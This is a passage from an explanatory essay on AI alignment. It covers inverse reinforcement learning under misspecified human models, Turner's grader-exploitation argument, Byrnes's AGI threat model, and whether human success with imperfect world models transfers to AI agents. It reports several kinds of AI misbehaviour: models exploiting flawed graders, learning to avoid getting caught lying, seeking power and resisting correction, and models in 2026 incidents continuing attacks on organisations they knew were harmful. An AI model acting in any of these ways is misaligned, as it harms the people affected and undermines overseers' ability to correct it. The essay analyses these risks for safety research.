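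One hundred people saw the same routes, and 70% got this case right, while at least 98% were right in three easier cases. However, participants had been told in the instructions that travellers might overlook the openings, and the successful algorithm had this possibility built in. An observer outside the laboratory would have to think of that possibility without being told.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* applies a similar idea to driving. It assumes that drivers plan with value-guided construals of the scene, but that each driver also has a habit of noticing or ignoring certain objects. Someone who learned to drive in a warm place may ignore ice, for example. For each possible set of habits $\lambda$, the method calculates how likely the driver is to form each construal $C$, and how likely the observed trip $\zeta$ is if the driver plans with that construal.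 It then chooses the habits that make the trip most likely:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C P(\zeta \mid C)\, P_\lambda(C)$$

The researchers simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, and gave 100 of the driver's trips to a standard algorithm. The algorithm could explain the trips only by adding a reward for driving on ice, more randomness or a different discount factor. Even its best explanation didn't reproduce the driving, because the simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the inferred driver mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

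The new method estimated most habits well for 1,000 simulated drivers, but was less accurate for the tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even drivers with this tendency usually watch for them, so their driving gives little evidence of it. The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving from each. But the researchers generated all of these drivers with the same model that the method assumes. They also gave the method the drivers' goals, so they haven't yet tested whether it can distinguish a driver who missed the ice from one who didn't mind it.

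Learning both an agent's goal and how it plans from behaviour alone may be impossible without further assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out absurd ones. A courier who always takes the faster road could be a good planner who wants to arrive early, or someone who wants to arrive late and always picks the worst plan for doing so. People dismiss the second explanation because they already know something about other people, and an AI would need similar knowledge.

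### When a small error about a person becomes a large error about their goal

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how strongly errors in the model affect the inferred goal. In a December 2023 talk, the computer scientist Anca Dragan said that even an almost perfect model can lead to a disastrous inference if its small error is in the wrong place. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains the proof.

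An observer who infers a person's goal from their actions can be badly wrong even when the observer's model of how that person behaves is nearly right. Hong and colleagues show this for people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but is much more likely to take precisely those actions. The extra probability covers such narrow ranges that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But the observer has seen only those actions, so the squared error in the inferred goal can be more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

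They also found a condition under which errors stay small. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that describe a person's goal, such as how much they like chocolate. For each possible choice, consider how the logarithm of its probability changes with $\theta$. If every such curve bends downward by at least a fixed amount $c$, the behaviour is strongly log-concave. Then a choice that has started to become less likely as $\theta$ increases can't become more likely again. If this holds for both the real person $\pi^*$ and the observer's model $\tilde\pi$, and only one goal fits the data best, then

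$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred goal, $\theta^*$ is the true one and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a better estimate of the goal. But because the limit applies to the squared error, reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the limit on the typical error only tenfold. Dragan said that the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

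For a person with false beliefs about the world, the guarantee gets weaker as they plan further ahead, because Hong and colleagues' limit on the divergence grows with the square of the effective horizon. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a horizon of ten steps and beliefs that differ from the observer's assumption by just 0.01, the limit is 10. The observer's model could then make the person's actions seem about 22,000 times less likely than they are, so the formula guarantees very little.

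The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The AI had to infer where each player was trying to land. Its estimates improved as its model of the players improved, with no sudden failures. However, the goal was a single number, which leaves less room for mistakes than most human goals.

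In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly modelling a person as noisily rational harmed inference about what the person wants much more than the irrational behaviour did. For example, a walker who looks only four steps ahead may go to a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes that the walker can see both will think the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

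Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward values, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. They instead compare how two reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the transition model or the discount factor that the person plans with, the error in the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

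The reason is that large rewards can cancel out under one set of probabilities but not under another. Suppose a courier thinks the bridge is open half the time, and values a trip by bridge at 5 points less than a trip by tunnel. An observer works out this preference but assumes that the courier puts the probability at 0.51. If the tunnel counts as 0, one reward function that fits is −985 for an open bridge and +1,015 for a closed one, since

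$$0.51 \times (-985) + 0.49 \times 1{,}015 = -5$$

With the true probability of 0.5, the same rewards average +15. An AI that adopted this goal would take the bridge, which the courier wanted to avoid.

Nobody would seriously propose that goal for a courier, and an observer who assumed that couriers care only about travel time would never infer it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible goals in this way might avoid the problem, but the true goal must still be among those that remain. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible goal, but it doesn't show how often inference fails for the goals people actually have.

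### Do people keep their goals when their concepts change?

People have changed their models of the world many times without giving up most of their goals. They wanted warm houses when they thought heat was a fluid, and still wanted them after learning that it is the motion of molecules. The new theory had to predict how the same stoves would change the readings on the same thermometers, so it was easy to see what a warm house meant in the new terms.

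A comment on Wentworth's essay argues that an AI should learn from how people adapt their goals when their world model changes, instead of applying a fixed formula. People don't always do this well, so the AI should follow the methods they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a person wants to be free of depression, and psychologists find that it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another rather than a single condition. The person will probably still want help, and may trust a psychiatrist to judge their progress better than they can themselves. They can let someone with a different model pursue their goal, as long as they have reason to trust that person's judgement.

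Some goals are harder to carry over to a new world model. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. These examples don't measure how often people keep their goals. Someone who has changed their mind judges the result by their new values, so they may not notice what they have lost.

The reply is more convincing for AI systems that have learned human concepts. In a talk in October 2024, Dragan recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards, because it wouldn't know that anyone valued the cards. Current language models know this, but it is still difficult to make an AI pursue what it knows people want. Dragan described a model that was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked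 to explain its answer, but accepted it when asked only for yes or no. In the UK replays, Mythos 5 likewise continued attacks that it could correctly describe as harmful.

Dragan also argues that an AI that misunderstands people's wishes is easier to correct than one that knows it is acting against them. The AI that misunderstands has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people can notice the mistake and intervene, especially if it asks before taking important actions. Dragan recommends that an AI remain uncertain about people's goals instead of settling on a single estimate. The robot courier with the new map could then ask the dispatcher about a quiet street in a formerly congested zone. Remaining uncertain helps when the evidence fits several goals, but as Dragan notes, it doesn't correct consistently biased feedback.

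## Does human success with imperfect models answer the concern about AI?

People make plans all day from models that are crude and partly false, and most of those plans work out. This suggests an argument for worrying less about AI agents:

1. People plan with simplified and partly false models of the world.
2. They usually reach their goals without causing a disaster.
3. Learned agents resemble people in the ways that make this possible.
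4. So an agent's having a wrong model is not, by itself, a reason to expect disaster.

The experiments with mazes, treasure chests and supply chains support the first premise. The second is true of everyday plans, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. If a person has carried out 10,000 plans without a disaster, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, since one person in twenty would have no disasters in that many plans at that rate. An AI system that carried out ten million plans a day at the same rate would cause 3,000 disasters a day. Pooling many people's records rules out much lower rates, but only for the kinds of plans that people make.

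People also tend to judge success by what happens to the planner, while the concern about AI is mostly about harm to others. Players who governed the simulated region of Tanaland, for example, could cause a famine there without going hungry themselves.

The courier's case is enough to establish this modest conclusion, because a courier who slightly overestimates the chance that the bridge is open still takes the right road. The dispute is over whether human success makes it likely that AI agents will be safe too, which depends on the third premise.

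### Three ways to do harm

The argument treats three concerns as if they were one. A robot courier can illustrate all of them.

The robot's map may still show a bridge that closed last year, so the robot drives to the bridge and reaches its destination late. This is a failure of competence, and a more accurate map would prevent it.

Or the map may be nearly perfect but show a road across the river where there is none. In this case, an example of exploited error, a robot that compares thousands of routes to find the fastest will probably choose one that uses the false road, because the mistake makes that route look so quick.

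A robot that misreads its goal, as in the wedding cake example, can do harm even with a perfect world model, because a more accurate model only makes it better at doing the wrong thing.

Most of the human evidence concerns incompetent failure. Whether it also applies to exploited error depends on how an agent chooses among plans.

### Wanting the result or wanting the grade

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has made the best case that AI agents can avoid exploiting their own errors. In essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner argued that the optimizer's curse is severe only for an agent that searches every possible plan for the one it rates highest. People don't plan that way, and Turner sees no need for an AI to do so.

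Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. One common proposal combines an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that optimises only for the grade will look for plans that the grader rates highly, including plans it overrates. The grader can be the agent's own world model plus a formula that counts the diamonds in the predicted future. In that case, an exhaustive search favours plans for which the model is badly wrong.

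Turner thinks simple goals, such as planting flowers, have this problem as much as complicated ones. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor.

To explain the alternative, Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school and who can choose what he will care about. She could make him value working hard and behaving well, or make him value doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well.

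At first the two boys would act alike. But the boy who values his mother's judgement has a mental model of her, and he picks the plan that this model rates highest. She has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly improves her opinion of any plan that involves being near him, so the boy starts spending time near the teacher. As the boy gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in the model. If he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model rates this at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for such tricks, because they don't involve any work.

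The boy who values hard work still plans. In Turner's account, the boy's friends are talking about a video game before school. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in math class, so he brings up a homework problem and starts to walk away. He uses his world model to predict his own thoughts and change them. Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds could likewise predict that looking for ways to fool itself would produce few diamonds, and so avoid looking.

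Such an agent can still make mistakes. Turner gives the example of choosing among three research projects and rejecting the best one because of a bad mood. That mistake might waste a month but is unlikely to kill anyone.

With the model that hugely overrates one plan in a thousand, a person who compares three randomly chosen plans has about a 0.3% chance of including a badly overrated one, while a planner that compares 9,000 has a chance of over 99.9%. But people make many decisions, and after 1,000 choices among three plans, a person has a 95% chance of having chosen at least one badly overrated plan. Narrow search makes these mistakes rarer but doesn't prevent them, so people also need to be able to survive the ones they make.

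### Can a capable agent avoid strong selection?

One reader objected that Turner's argument applies only to simple, fixed graders that judge an enormous range of plans solely by their results. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion known patterns, so that a few bad patterns would do little harm. It could also mark down a plan for seeming shady. After talking with this reader, Turner clarified that the criticism covers only agents that are mainly or only trying to increase the grade. It doesn't cover someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

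The same reader argued that giving an AI the right values directly only moves the problem, because the AI and its programmer may have different ideas of what counts as a diamond. If the AI fills a warehouse with something that only it considers diamonds, the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole, even though it was never trying to fool a grader.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an AI capable of difficult things must somehow select its plans strongly. If it compares only three plans, something had to come up with three good ones. Those plans might resemble ones that have worked before, which Shah thinks would make an AI safer for a while, but people would eventually want it to do new things. If the plans instead come from the AI's values, its designers need a reliable way to instil the right values. The mother, for example, might accidentally produce a boy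 who values challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person's love of candy consists of thousands of small habits, and losing one doesn't end it. Shah accepted that imperfect values can be good enough, but worried about values aimed at the wrong thing. If designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for it, the AI may learn to value pictures.

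Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that designers can specify the wrong value in either design, but an agent that wants high grades has another possible gap, between the grade and what the grade is meant to measure. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number, though nobody in the exchange had measurements of either.

Strong selection can also happen in training, which Turner deliberately excludes from the criticism. The controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained to play Doom didn't compare plans during the game, but its training had selected for tricks that worked only in the imitation of the game. We therefore can't tell whether an agent will exploit errors in its model just by counting the plans it considers before acting.

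Turner's distinction identifies a real difference between agents and explains why people can get by with evaluations that an exhaustive search would exploit. But many current planners that use learned world models search for the highest predicted score. Human success is therefore reassuring about agents that don't search this way, which engineers could build and perhaps have built in some cases, but not about AI agents in general.

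### Can a wrong model produce a wrong goal?

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an essay on AI alignment, proposes testing designs for altruistic AI on small societies of agents inside sealed simulations. One participant in the discussion of that proposal said that errors in such an agent can come from its world model, its planning or its utility function, which scores outcomes. The participant thought some error in the world model and planning was inevitable, but argued that it doesn't systematically push an agent towards the wrong goal.

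This claim is plausible for the agent the participant first described, whose programmers write its utility function by hand. A courier with a bad map still wants to deliver the parcel. But the claim doesn't rule out accidents or exploited errors, since both can happen to an agent with the right goal. It is also weaker for an agent that learns what to value, because a mistake about what caused a reward can become a mistake about what is good.

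Byrnes (2021), in *My AGI Threat Model*, gives a human example. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with the flu.

Byrnes expects future AI to have a learned world model, a learned value function that scores the concepts in that model, and a planner. All three keep learning while the AI is in use. Programmers write a reward function, which scores what happens and so gradually adjusts the learned values. But the planner uses the learned values to choose plans, so it may carry out a plan that the reward function would later score badly.

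The learned values can go wrong even if the rewards are sensible. Punishing an AI each time someone catches it lying could teach it to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught, and both lessons fit the same history of rewards. Motives can also undermine each other. A person who likes candy but wants to be healthy may throw out all the candy when they aren't hungry. An AI with several balanced motives might similarly act on one of them in a way that disables the rest.

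A change in the world model can also upset values that seemed settled. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything is conscious. When it applies its old values to this new picture of the world, it no longer values people more than ants.

None of this amounts to a catastrophe yet. Byrnes gets there with six assumptions:

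- The learned values sometimes lead an AI to seek power and resist correction, and programmers can't easily fix this.
- More and more groups become able to build such an AI, and others can't easily monitor or stop them.
- Nobody has a convincing argument that making this kind of AI safe is impossible, so people keep trying.
- No easy, low-risk test shows whether a safety method works.
- No safer design is available in time.
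- Misaligned AIs can do enormous damage even if other AIs are safe.

If all six assumptions hold, Byrnes expects a series of worsening accidents over some years, ending in an irreversible catastrophe. The assumptions rest on arguments rather than measurements, and some are open to dispute. For example, one commenter replied that AI developers mostly train a system before deploying it, so an AI might not need to keep changing its values after deployment.

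In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes this kind of AI from language models, which get most of their abilities by imitating human text. In an invented example, a language model's chance of producing a difficult proof might be $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after practice on problems with checkable answers. By far the largest proportional improvement comes from imitating text, which also gives the model people's ordinary habits and decency.

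An AI that learned mainly from rewards would not acquire human social drives by watching people. If it saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn where to get ice cream and how long it takes, but it wouldn't start caring whether that person looked sad. Most people do care, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. Such an AI could learn and plan much as people do and still lack the drives that keep most people from treating others as obstacles. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because similar ways of modelling the world don't guarantee similar goals.

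Some researchers find language models reassuring. *How hard a problem is alignment* cites their properties as a main reason for growing less pessimistic over the past five years, though its rough guess is that only 10% to 20% of alignment work is done. Byrnes thinks the reassurance weakens as developers do more training that rewards success by any means. The 2026 security tests, in which language models reasoned their way into attacking real organisations, show that imitating people is not complete protection.

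Byrnes also gives a reason for optimism about agents that keep learning. As soon as such an agent tries something new, the reward function scores the result and adjusts the agent's values, so a mistaken value may not last long. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing another AI or editing the reward function, and things the agent deliberately never tries, as a person may avoid an addictive drug for fear of coming to like it. Even outside these cases, the adjustment won't correct the agent's values if the reward function rewards the wrong thing.

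### Testing the comparison with people

People's success with imperfect models depends on how they plan and in what situations. The table compares these conditions with those of AI agents. The comparison applies mainly to incompetent failure and exploited error, because an agent with a misread goal can meet every condition and still pursue the wrong thing.

| Condition | Does the human evidence transfer? | What would change the verdict |
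|---|---|---|
| Breadth of search | Yes, for agents that compare a few familiar plans. No, for planners that score thousands. | Tests in which real results keep improving as the search widens |
| Planning horizon | Yes, for short plans with frequent replanning. Only weakly for long ones. | Predicted and real results that stay close as plans get longer |
| Speed of feedback | Yes, if the results quickly expose the error. | Evidence that agents notice errors that don't make their actions fail |
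| Reversibility | No, if nobody can undo the action. | Safeguards that reliably stop or delay such actions |
| Range of new situations | Partly. It depends on how much relevant experience the agent has. | Good results in unfamiliar situations that the agent doesn't take for tests |
| Shared errors | No, if many copies act on the same model. | Evidence that the agents seldom fail in the same cases |

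An agent's breadth of search (the first row) can change even if its world model doesn't. If computing gets cheaper, the same agent can simulate more plans before each decision, and its record from when it compared only a few would be a poor guide to what it will do.

People complete projects that take years, usually without having predicted accurately how they would go. As with the Sydney Opera House, they can recover from a bad forecast by changing the plan, the budget or the goal. An AI agent with the same freedom to revise could benefit in the same way, but human success is little evidence that an agent would succeed by carrying out a long plan without revising it.

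Some AI agents get faster feedback than people. An agent that writes software can run its program and see an error message within seconds, while a player in the beer game waits weeks of game time for a delivery. But fast feedback corrects only errors that affect what the agent sees. If an agent mistakes a real company's computer for a simulated one, it may see nothing that reveals the mistake.

Reversibility affects how much all the other conditions matter. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake each time it acts. Over 1,000 actions, it will make one on average. If someone can repair the damage from each mistake in an hour, repairs will take about an hour in total. If the damage is permanent, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through all 1,000 actions without causing any. Human success with imperfect models doesn't justify accepting those odds, because people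 have mostly learned from mistakes that they and others survived.

Requiring human approval for irreversible actions would make the human and AI cases more alike, but only if someone can recognise those actions in advance. A robot's designers can list some of them, such as cutting a cable, but an agent may not know that strangers will install software it publishes.

People can often handle new situations by using general knowledge. For example, a person in an unfamiliar city knows how streets usually work and can ask for directions. Language models also have broad knowledge from human writing, so human success with imperfect models is more relevant to them than to a robot that has learned only from recordings of a few tasks.

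An agent can also make its own situation unfamiliar. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning thinks of new plans and new ways to understand its surroundings, so tests of an earlier version may no longer apply. People also change as they learn, but usually slowly and among others who notice, and a person can't be copied a million times as an AI could be.

Robots that share a world model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 1,000 human couriers has a 1% chance of taking a closed road on any given day, and their mistakes are independent. About ten of them go wrong each day, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 robots use one model that is wrong about conditions that occur on one day in a hundred. The average number of mistakes is the same, but all of them happen on the day those conditions occur. A delivery company can cope with ten late parcels a day much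 more easily than with 1,000 at once.

Human errors aren't fully independent either, as the beer game showed. But people have different experiences and often disagree, so they have a chance to catch one another's errors. Copies of an AI may make the same error even when they work separately. In one of the 2026 incidents, four runs of the same model attacked the same company.

Using several AI systems would help only if they really differed from each other. In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, one reader expected advanced AIs to be rather similar. Byrnes expected developers to try many designs while none was safe, and then to copy the first one that seemed to work. Engineers who find an error in a copied design can correct it in every copy at once. But if the design only seemed to work, its hidden errors would spread to every copy before anyone found them.
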